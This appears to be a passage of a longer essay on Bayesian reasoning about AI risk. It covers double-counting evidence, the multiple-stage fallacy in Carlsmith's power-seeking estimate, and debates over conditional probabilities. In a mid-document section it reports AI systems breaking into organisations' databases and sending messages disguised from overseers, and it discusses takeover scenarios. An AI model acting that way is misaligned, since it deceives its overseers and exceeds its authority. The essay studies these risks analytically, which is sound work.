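If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for AI researchers, but it is unlikely to be near zero, because many of them changed their minds after using the same few chatbots and reading the same few arguments. When Hinton and Bengio both became more worried in the spring of 2023, this gave outsiders less new evidence than two independent changes of mind would have.

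Other people's opinions can still be informative when they share a source. Suppose Helen is unsure whether the new model deserves a ratio of 3. If colleagues who understand the training process better than she does also judge it to be 3, she has reason to trust the figure. Their agreement helps her interpret the model correctly, but the model is still only one observation.

### Raising every factor in a chain

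Forecasters often split a catastrophe into stages and multiply a probability for each. For Helen's two claims the calculation is:

P(T and D) = P(T) × P(D | T)

Before E, this is 0.40 × 0.44, or 0.176. After E it should be 0.253. Suppose Helen updates by revising each factor in turn. She raises P(T) from 0.40 to 0.53. Because E also raised her credence in D by about 14%, from 0.38 to 0.43, she raises the second factor by the same proportion, from 0.44 to 0.50. Multiplying the two gives 0.268, which is too high.

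She was right to change both factors, but she changed the second by too much:

| | Before E | After E | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(T) | 0.400 | 0.533 | 33% |
| P(D) | 0.380 | 0.433 | 14% |
| P(D given T) | 0.440 | 0.475 | 8% |
| P(T and D) | 0.176 | 0.253 | 44% |

The second factor is her credence in D on the supposition that AI arrives by 2035. An early arrival would itself be evidence that scaling had worked, so supposing it raises S from 0.40 to 0.70 before she considers E at all. E then raises S only from 0.70 to 0.875:

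before E: P(D | T) = 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.44

after E: P(D | T) = 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.475

Part of what she would have learned about S from E is already in the supposition, so she counts that part twice if she gives the second factor the full 14%.

The mistake is small here, since Helen raised the product by 9.2 percentage points when it should have risen by 7.7. It can grow when an estimate has more factors (the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's has six) or when the factors depend more heavily on the same underlying fact. Helen can avoid it by changing S first and recalculating everything else from it. Someone without an explicit S can go through the factors in order, assume at each one that the earlier stages have happened, and ask how much the news still raises that factor.

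### Tuning and testing on the same data

Climate scientists disagree about whether data used to adjust a model can also count as evidence for it, which sounds like double-counting. Nobody knows exactly how much aerosols, small particles that come partly from industry, cool the planet. Modellers therefore tune, or calibrate, their model by choosing the value that makes it best fit past temperatures. Many climate scientists hold that this fit shouldn't then increase confidence in the model, because the modellers have already used the data.

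Steele and Werndl disagree. They argue that, in Bayesian terms, it is entirely proper to use the same data to tune a model and to confirm it. They treat a model with an unknown value as a family of versions, one for each possible value. The data tune the model by making some versions more probable than others. The probability of the data given the whole family is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each one was before anyone saw the data. If that average is higher than a rival family's, the data also support the family, without being used a second time.

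The same reasoning applies to scaling. Suppose someone thinks that scaling, if it works, is equally likely to need ten times today's computing power or ten thousand times. They think the new model had an 80% chance of existing by now on the tenfold version, 40% on the ten-thousandfold version, and 20% if scaling doesn't work. The average if scaling works is 60%, so the likelihood ratio is 3. This person should raise their credence in scaling from 0.40 to 0.67 and also consider the tenfold version twice as likely as the ten-thousandfold one. They can legitimately use the new model in this way both to tune their theory and to test it.

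They would go wrong if they first settled on the version of the theory that best fits the model and then compared its 80% with the 20%, which gives a ratio of 4 and a credence of 0.73. They had no reason to prefer that version until they saw the model, so they can't use its 80% as the probability that the theory as a whole gave to what they saw.

The philosopher John Worrall defends a stricter rule. Data used to set a theory's adjustable values support the resulting version over other versions, but they do not support the theory itself. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, and most people think this supports Copernicus's theory more than Ptolemy's. Worrall's rule explains this judgement, because the backward motion follows from the basic geometry of Copernicus's theory, whereas Ptolemaic astronomers adjusted their theory to fit it.

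Steele and Werndl (2016) show in *Model-Selection Theory* that Worrall's rule holds in some cases but not in general. In one case where it holds, two theories each have three adjustable numbers and allow no random error, and every version of both is equally probable at the start. Three data points may then rule out all but one version of each theory without changing how probable either theory is. If a fourth point fits one surviving version and refutes the other, only that point favours one theory over the other.

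Some views of AI alignment may be flexible enough to fit an obedient chatbot or a disobedient one equally well. If opposing views are just as flexible, then seeing how a chatbot behaves may help someone choose a version of their view, but it is no evidence for the view itself.

Steele and Werndl agree that using the same evidence in two successive updates is a mistake, and they warn that it can happen when a prior already reflects the data. For example, the AI researchers whose median answer gave the AI Impacts date of 2047 already knew about ChatGPT. Someone who starts from 2047 and then moves to an earlier date because ChatGPT is impressive has probably counted it twice. They could instead start from the summer 2022 survey, which gave 2060, and then update on ChatGPT.

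Without such a record, the remedy is to imagine what one would have believed without seeing the evidence. Howson and others took this approach to Mercury's orbit, and it is no easier to apply to chatbots. Few people can say with much confidence what they would now think about AI if nobody had released ChatGPT.

### A revised estimate from 2026

A writer raised their published probability of catastrophe from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42% in 2026. The estimate starts from eleven claims, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon or that intelligence brings moral goodness. Catastrophe requires all of them to be false, so the writer gives each a probability of being false and multiplies these together. The product was 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026. The writer then adjusts it for other people's opinions.

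Several of the changes come from the same year's incidents. AI systems had broken into other organizations' databases and sent one another messages disguised from human overseers, while admitting that such actions were wrong. The writer took this as weak evidence against the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness, and that evidence raises the probability of catastrophe. But AI companies and governments had responded to the incidents with alarm, which made the writer more hopeful that people could identify and stop a dangerous system, and this lowers the probability.

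The incidents can support both claims without being counted twice, because how the systems behaved bears on the first claim and how people reacted bears on the second. Someone could have known about the break-ins without knowing whether any government would care. The second claim is also about what people would do if a misaligned human-level AI emerged, so the writer isn't using the bad behaviour again. The two probabilities of averting catastrophe moved in opposite directions, so the writer probably wasn't answering both questions from one general feeling about AI.

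The adjustment for other people's opinions is less clear. In 2025 the writer lowered the estimate partly because AI developers and government officials, who knew the most, did not seem worried. In 2026 the writer dropped that adjustment for two reasons. First, it had been naive to treat their silence as reassuring. Correcting that mistake needs no new evidence. Second, many insiders were now giving warnings. If the incidents prompted those warnings, the warnings rest partly on evidence the writer had already used.

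The writer also gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Superforecasters had watched much of the same AI progress as the writer. But the average of two estimates lies between them, whereas multiplying likelihood ratios can push the result beyond both, so averaging here doesn't exaggerate the shared evidence.

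Most of the rise had little to do with new evidence, as the writer acknowledges. Applying the new weights to the old figure of 37.5% would have given 15.5%, so the year's events account for only about 2 of the 14 percentage points and the change of method for the rest.

The writer could also test the part of the change that did come from events. The product of the eleven factors rose from 37.5% to 42.22%, which means the odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of about 1.2. The writer could set the factors aside, treat the whole year as one observation, and ask whether a year like this one was about 1.2 times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it would be otherwise. If the answer is only 1.1 times, the writer has probably counted the full effect of some event in several factors, even if each change looked reasonable by itself.

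## Why multiplying premises goes wrong when they share a cause

Many estimates of AI risk, like that writer's, are made by multiplying the probabilities of several claims. The best known is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The product can be badly wrong even when every probability looks sensible, because a single underlying fact may affect several of the claims.

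### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems also make plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the chance that such systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. For each premise after the first, he assumed that all the earlier ones were true:

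| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
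| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. The note gave only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he changed his mind about one premise or several.

Carlsmith's arithmetic follows the chain rule, which for three claims is:

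P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is a theorem, and it holds however closely the claims are related. The hard part is estimating the conditional probabilities. To arrive at 40% for the fifth premise, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which the first four had come true and ask what he would believe there. In that world, companies have deployed dangerous systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, so he would presumably have learned a lot about those companies and about how hard AI is to control.

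### Two models of the world

Suppose Clara is considering a catastrophe that requires five stages. She gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two models of how the world works. On the pessimistic model, developers and governments handle new dangers badly, and each stage has a 0.9 chance of happening if the earlier ones have. On the optimistic model, they handle new dangers well, and each stage has a 0.3 chance. If she knew which model was true, learning that one stage had happened would give her no information about the next.

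Clara's credence in any single stage, considered by itself, is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. If she multiplies five of these, she gets 0.6⁵, or 0.078. But no model she believes in gives every stage 0.6. She should multiply within each model and then average the results:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.296

The correct answer is nearly four times the other one. Each stage is three times as likely on the pessimistic model as on the optimistic one, so each stage that happens should triple her odds on the pessimistic model:

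| Stage | Credence in pessimistic model beforehand | Chance of this stage given the earlier ones | Correct product | Product using 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

By the fifth stage, she should be almost certain that the pessimistic model is true and give the stage a probability of 0.89. This follows from supposing that four bad things have already happened, though it may feel overconfident to someone who started out undecided.

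Clara can also go wrong by conditioning too little. Suppose she updates after each stage but gives the evidence only half its proper strength, multiplying her odds by the square root of 3 instead of by 3. Her five figures are then 0.60, 0.68, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84. They rise, as they should, but their product is only 0.21.

A shared cause can also make the product too high. Suppose the first of two stages has a chance of 0.9 on one model and 0.3 on the other, and the second has 0.3 and 0.9. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, on either model, but multiplying the stages' average chances of 0.6 gives 0.36. Some of Carlsmith's premises may be related like this. He expected a good number of warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any really damaging one. If AI systems are hard to align and misbehave early and openly, the third premise becomes more likely,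 but people also get more warning, which could make the fourth and fifth less likely.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his figures were unstable. Low-end estimates for all six premises gave about 0.1%, and high-end estimates gave about 40%. If he gave a one-in-four chance to the outlook behind the high-end figures, that would contribute 10 percentage points to his total. He also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range. This narrowed the spread of results, but he noted that it missed some correlations. If a computer draws the probabilities separately, a high draw for one premise will usually come with middling draws for the others, whereas a person who is wrong about one premise may be wrong about several for the same reason.

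### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in 2016 and named it the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, and concluded that he had at most a 2% chance of being nominated.

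By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25% at that point. According to the article, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and his mistake was more likely in the last two stages. By the chain rule, if he had kept his 1 in 16 for the first four stages but used 75% for the last two together, his forecast would have been 4.7% instead of 1.6%, which is still low but three times as high. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because market prices in March also reflected information that nobody could have deduced from Trump passing four stages.

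Yudkowsky's objection has three parts. The most important is that people update too little when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. Even someone who knows that the probabilities must be conditional, as Silver did, finds it hard to be as surprised by an imaginary success as by a real one.

He also objected that people overlook alternative routes to an outcome. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the probability that all of them happen, which is lower than the probability of the outcome if it can happen without some of them.

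Finally, people are reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. The number of stages is largely a matter of choice. Carlsmith used six, while *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes much the same argument in four: capable systems exist, some have goals that conflict with ours, some of those seek power, and this disempowers humanity. Someone who assigned 70% to every stage would get 24% from the four-stage version and 12% from a six-stage one.

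Yudkowsky called staged estimates "a doomed methodology." Two of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this objection to Carlsmith's estimate. On the forum thread for *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe meant 95% confidence that there wouldn't be one. The world looked to him to be heading for catastrophe, so he thought an analysis that produced such high confidence in the opposite probably contained a methodological mistake. His first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy.

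In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares took a version of the argument with only three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, because he had produced the numbers quickly and thought he hadn't allowed properly for the fallacy. He also gave some probability to catastrophes that didn't quite fit the three premises.

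### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this in his report. He warned that people may fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He also warned that adding premises may lower the final probability, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. For this last reason, he called his estimate a lower bound and said he would raise it by perhaps one or two percentage points.

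He thought the omitted routes were fairly minor. A company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that wasn't attractive to deploy, or researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He told Bensinger that he didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they did make up half, the total would be about 10%, twice the estimate that leaves them out.

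Splitting the outcome into fewer stages can also cause errors, because someone who estimates the probability of catastrophe in a single step may not notice how many things have to happen first. Carlsmith argued that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

To test whether the number of stages mattered, he added an appendix with other versions of the argument. The three-premise version, which Soares used, merges the question of incentives into the others:

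| Premise by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

In two further versions, Carlsmith estimated the probability that things would turn out well, and got about 95%. The agreement between versions is weak evidence that the method is sound, because he tried to keep his figures consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Giving each version to different people would have been a better test.

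Soares used Carlsmith's format and arrived at 77%, so the format doesn't force a low number. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on the first premise, 2.7 on the second and nearly 5 on the third. Carlsmith had predicted something like this in the forum discussion, where he doubted that people who rejected his conclusion would accept his premises and object only to multiplying them.

He also answered Bensinger's complaint about 95% confidence. Suppose Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if his next prediction will be right, the world looks the same to us now, so we should still think he is probably wrong. So giving a low probability to something that might be true isn't enough to show that a method is bad. This seems right, but it doesn't address Clara's problem, which is whether the low probability follows from her own beliefs.

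Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistake of thinking that the chain rule is false. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people wrongly treat optional stages as required and fail to imagine what they would have learned from the earlier stages. But those are errors in the numbers people put into the rule.

### Does splitting an outcome into stages help?

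Whether the method tends to help is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had explained this in a footnote. He also said he had not added steps to get a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

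Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to take several imagined surprises into account, and thought people should therefore take such predictions less seriously. An earlier version of his estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thought the method worked well in business, where companies estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something.

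That success may not carry over to AI. A company can count how many of the people who opened an account went on to buy something. Those people are probably keener than the average visitor, and the count already reflects that. Nobody has a sample of civilizations that reached Carlsmith's fourth premise, so anyone estimating its probability has to imagine how those civilizations would differ from the average one.

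In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Gregory Lewis defended the method from his experience of forecasting. He had used chains of up to four steps and thought they helped because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. After an international incident, for instance, people jump to the possibility of war without considering what would have to happen in between. If Lewis is right, splitting an outcome into stages corrects one bias but exposes people to another, so it could make their estimates more or less accurate overall.

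### Correlations between reviewers

Open Philanthropy invited people to review Carlsmith's report, and several gave their own probabilities for his premises. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, converted these to log odds and measured, for each pair of premises, whether reviewers who gave one a high probability also tended to give the other a high probability. Six premises make 15 pairs, and 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. If each correlation had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of at least 13 being positive would have been only 0.4%.

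The post advised putting almost no trust in this result. Its author had left out one reviewer and had to invent some of Soares's figures. Soares had given 95% for what Carlsmith treated as two premises and another 95% for what Carlsmith treated as three, so the author split each 95% into equal factors. That gave one person five very high figures, which could make many of the correlations positive in such a small group. The 15 correlations also aren't independent, since each premise appears in five of them. The author admitted that the post might have omitted the result if it had come out the other way.

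Correlation between reviewers' answers is also different from dependence between premises. Suppose one reviewer gives every stage 0.9 and another gives every stage 0.3. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet each may think the stages are independent, in which case multiplying gives the right result for that reviewer's beliefs. If every reviewer were instead as undecided as Clara, they would all give the same figures and their answers would show no correlation, even though each reviewer would believe that the stages depend heavily on one another.

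The two are connected when a reader can't tell which reviewer is right, because the reader then treats each reviewer's opinion as a possible model of the world. A reader who thinks Carlsmith and Soares are equally likely to be right should average their final answers, 5% and 77%, to get 41%. Averaging their answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives only 28%. Publishing a survey's average answer to each premise encourages readers to do the second calculation.

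Correlations between reviewers' estimates can also suggest what the shared cause is. According to *Multiple stages of fallacy*, people who expect sudden jumps in AI's abilities are likely to think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over. People who think incentives are powerful may expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. Someone who is unsure how sudden progress will be should first assign a probability to each possible answer, then estimate each premise under each answer.

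The same post argues that dependence between stages matters more than neglected routes, because in cases like Carlsmith's the outcome usually requires most of the premises. It also suggests one reason people update too little. Forecasters often make these estimates because someone disagrees with them. If the stages keep happening against a forecaster's expectations, that is evidence for the other person's worldview. But the forecaster may not understand that worldview well enough to use it. A trader who loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against Boeing on Thursday, even without knowing why the earlier bets failed.

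The post supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that gradually learn which mathematical statements are true. If a simple procedure produces an endless list of true statements, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1. The theorem describes only the long run, so it doesn't establish how much anyone should learn from four or five premises.

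### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. He listed five ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

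| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superhuman AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut dangerous systems down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The probabilities of failure multiply to 2.6%, a risk he considered appallingly high. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who passes the first few stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas alignment researchers could still succeed even if ordinary training fails.

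Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that you can think you are conditioning without actually doing it. His best evidence came from the reasons the blogger gave for the third stage. One was that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behaving as its trainers want. But the second stage was mainly about that kind of training, and the third stage assumes it has already failed. Another was that developers could notice an AI scheming. Harms doubted that noticing would fix anything unless it persuaded people to stop, and the blogger had already counted the possibility of people stopping in the first and fourth stages.

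Harms also suggested merging the second and third stages. This wouldn't change the 2.6%, since 30% of 30% is 9%. But the blogger would then have to say he was 91% confident that some alignment method would work in time, which sounds bolder than saying 70% twice.

How much the problem matters depends on what the blogger meant by 70%. Suppose he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy and a one-third chance that it is hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and more sophisticated methods each have a 10% chance of failing. If it is hard, each has a 70% chance. Considered separately, each then has a 30% chance of failing overall, as in his table. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is much more likely to be hard, so the chance that the sophisticated methods also fail rises to 57%. Using 57% instead of 30% for that step, and changing nothing else, raises the total from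 2.6% to 4.9%.

If he had already imagined ordinary training failing before he wrote down 70%, his estimate should stay at 2.6%. He said he had, which is some evidence that he did, but he also used reinforcement learning as a reason for optimism at the third stage, which is evidence that he didn't. It also matters what he meant by ordinary training. Harms first took him to mean training on human feedback, and later accepted that he may have meant current alignment methods in general. If he meant the latter, fewer methods are left for the third stage, and 70% is harder to justify.

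Harms also thought the list omitted some routes. A single hostile system might hold humanity to ransom even if most others were safe, or people might gradually lose control by handing more decisions to machines. He mentioned deliberate misuse too, but the blogger had given that a separate probability of 8%, more than three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI. Quoting 2.6% as the blogger's total estimate of AI risk is therefore a mistake.

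### When safety is the long chain

The same mistake can make people too pessimistic. Harms gave an example while criticizing the blogger's habit of choosing a cautious, middling figure for each step. To survive the next hundred years with superhuman AI, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. If each year's chance of survival seems to be about 99%, multiplying them gives only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred.

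Clara's method shows what has gone wrong. Suppose superhuman AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% chance of destroying humanity each year. The average risk in the first year is 1%. But the longer humanity survives, the more likely the AI is to be safe. Someone who imagines humanity reaching 2093 should put the risk for that year at about 0.4%. The overall chance of surviving the century is 57%.

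Some arguments for pessimism about alignment have the same structure. Someone might list 24 ways conditions will change once AI systems are too powerful for people to correct, and point out that safety methods must survive all of them. Even if the chance of surviving each change is 95%, the chance of surviving all 24 is only 29%. To be 90% confident of success, an optimist would have to put the chance of surviving each change at 99.6%, which sounds reckless.

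But the 24 changes may test one underlying thing, such as whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Suppose it is equally likely to carry over well, giving each change a 99% chance of causing no trouble, or badly, giving each a 91% chance. The average is still 95%, but the chance that none of the 24 causes trouble is now 44%. A similar argument would once have made it seem hopeless to build a program that could draw, since it would have to learn hands, birds, shadows and pleasing combinations of colours. These turned out to be related problems, and image generators learned to handle all of them. Pessimists can reply that developers had many attempts at image generation and that an ugly picture does no harm, whereas there might be no second attempt with an uncontrollable AI. That is a reason to expect lower probabilities in both the good and bad cases,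 but not to treat the changes as independent.

Pessimists often say that catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning any one of several routes would lead to it. Logically, this is the same as saying that safety is conjunctive, because humanity is safe only if every route is closed. Lewis warned that a list of fairly plausible routes can mislead people just as a list of doubtful stages can. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 67%. But suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile, in which case each route independently has a 40% chance, or robust, in which case none can lead to catastrophe. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of catastrophe is 46%.

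People's competence is a likely shared cause in both directions. When people are trying hard to achieve something, much of the uncertainty is about how capable and determined they are, and that affects every step. But a run of successes doesn't always mean that the next is more likely. Byrnes considers a development team that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. All three fixes worked, but the team failed to prevent any of the problems, so we should be less confident that it will prevent a fourth. If the fourth is one that nobody would survive to fix, the three repaired problems are evidence that disaster is more likely.

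## Which AI developments discriminate between optimistic and pessimistic models

An AI development should change someone's credence only to the extent that the views they are choosing between gave it different probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures how well the development discriminates between those views, which is called its diagnosticity. For example, a team's repair of three problems can be good or bad news about a fourth, depending on what one would have expected from a safe team and from an unsafe one.

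Suppose Clara still gives her optimistic and pessimistic models a credence of 0.5 each. An AI system then proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century. The proof is widely reported, but she had given it a 0.8 chance on both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credences don't change. In the same week, a company postpones a minor product because its own testers found a fault, and hardly anyone notices. Clara thinks this had a 0.6 chance on the optimistic model, in which developers handle dangers well, and a 0.2 chance on the pessimistic model, in which they handle them badly. Her odds on the optimistic model therefore rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and her probability of the five-stage catastrophe falls from 30% to 15%.

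A surprising development doesn't necessarily discriminate between the models either. If Clara had given the proof a 1% chance under both models, it would have surprised her but taught her nothing about which was true.

An observation can also be diagnostic for one question and useless for another. Suppose Clara gives 50% to human-level AI arriving by 2035 and, independently, 50% to alignment being hard. She gives two possible observations these probabilities:

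| Observation | AI by 2035 | AI later | Alignment hard | Alignment easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes month-long software projects alone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Researchers can reliably detect when a model is lying | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first observation would raise her credence in an early arrival to 75% without changing her view of alignment. The second would cut her credence that alignment is hard to 25% without changing her timeline. If she thought the two questions were connected, as Helen did through scaling, the software projects would also affect her view of alignment, but only as much as the connection justified.

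### Being moved by something you expected

If Clara had confidently expected the proof under both models, it would be a mistake for her to become gloomier when it arrived. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith worries that many people make this mistake, and admits to having made it himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the new ones in early 2023, part of him was still surprised, and he became more worried.

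The rule he appeals to is that a person's present credence must equal their expected future credence, meaning the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. With U for a catastrophe and E for some piece of evidence:

P(U) = P(E) × P(U | E) + P(not E) × P(U | not E)

In Carlsmith's example, written when GPT-6 was years away, someone thinks GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". They put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall probability of doom should therefore already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% today because GPT-6 seems remote, they are ignoring their own belief that it will probably be scary smart.

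The rule also limits the probability anyone should give to becoming much more worried. Suppose a person at 5% thinks there is a 60% chance that they will later be at 10% or more. Those cases alone would make their average future credence at least 6%, but the rule requires it to be 5%. So nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their credence doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold. The limit also applies to credences that double and then fall back, because the average must still equal the current credence if those cases are counted on the day they first double.

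A good Bayesian can predict the direction of their next update, although people sometimes think the rule forbids this. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Trump won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so their expected credence is still 99%.

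People should usually expect their estimates to move towards what they already think is true, so someone who considers catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried. There are exceptions, including one that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and that your estimated risk of dying will rise to 10%, even though you expect to survive.

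Some views of AI have this structure. A person may think that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of disaster, and that nobody will learn much about the size of that risk beforehand. They should expect to become slightly more worried as the years pass without progress stalling, just as the boat's passenger goes from 8% to 10%. A passenger who reaches 50% after seeing no sign must either have learned something about the size of the waterfall or have been wrong before.

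The equation limits how much an expected development can raise the probability of catastrophe. The second term on the right can't be negative, so P(U | E) is at most P(U) divided by P(E). Someone who gave a development an 80% chance can raise their catastrophe probability by at most a quarter of its current value when it happens, even if its failure to happen would have reduced that probability to zero. Carlsmith imagines a person who gives a scary-smart GPT-6 an 80% chance, and puts the probability of doom at 20% if it comes and 10% otherwise, which makes 18% overall. When they see it, they jump to 50%. Their earlier estimates imply a ceiling of 22.5%, and they should have moved to 20%, the probability they had already given for doom if the model came.

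Such a person can explain the jump in three ways. They may have learned more than they had predicted, for instance because the model was smarter than they had meant by "scary smart", or experts resigned in protest at the same time. Their old conditional estimate may have been too low because they had never seriously imagined the situation. Or their new reaction may be excessive, like that of someone with a fear of flying who thinks a crash is likely once they are on the plane. Carlsmith says choosing between the last two is a judgement call. He tends to trust his later self, who has more data, and thinks he should do so equally when that later self is less frightened.

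He applies this to his six-premise estimate from 2021, which implied a risk of only about 8% (5% divided by 65%) once the systems he was worried about existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing those systems. His estimate also later doubled, which he should have thought less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might justify the increase, but thinks he may simply have been wrong at first.

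A person whose old figure was a mistake has no reason to stay near it for consistency. The limits apply to people whose credences were sound to begin with. They are useful mainly as a warning, since a person who keeps exceeding them is probably failing to consider the future or reacting to how vivid it has become.

### A search for diagnostic questions

One way to avoid surprises of this kind is to ask people in advance which developments would change their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence should change those views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament.

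The project recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued for eight weeks on a forum and in moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

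Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events that would change people's estimates if they happened by 2030. The staff turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose a few for forecasts of about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event, C, and their probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe without the event from the rule about expected credence.

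They then scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Their published figures fit this formula:

value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

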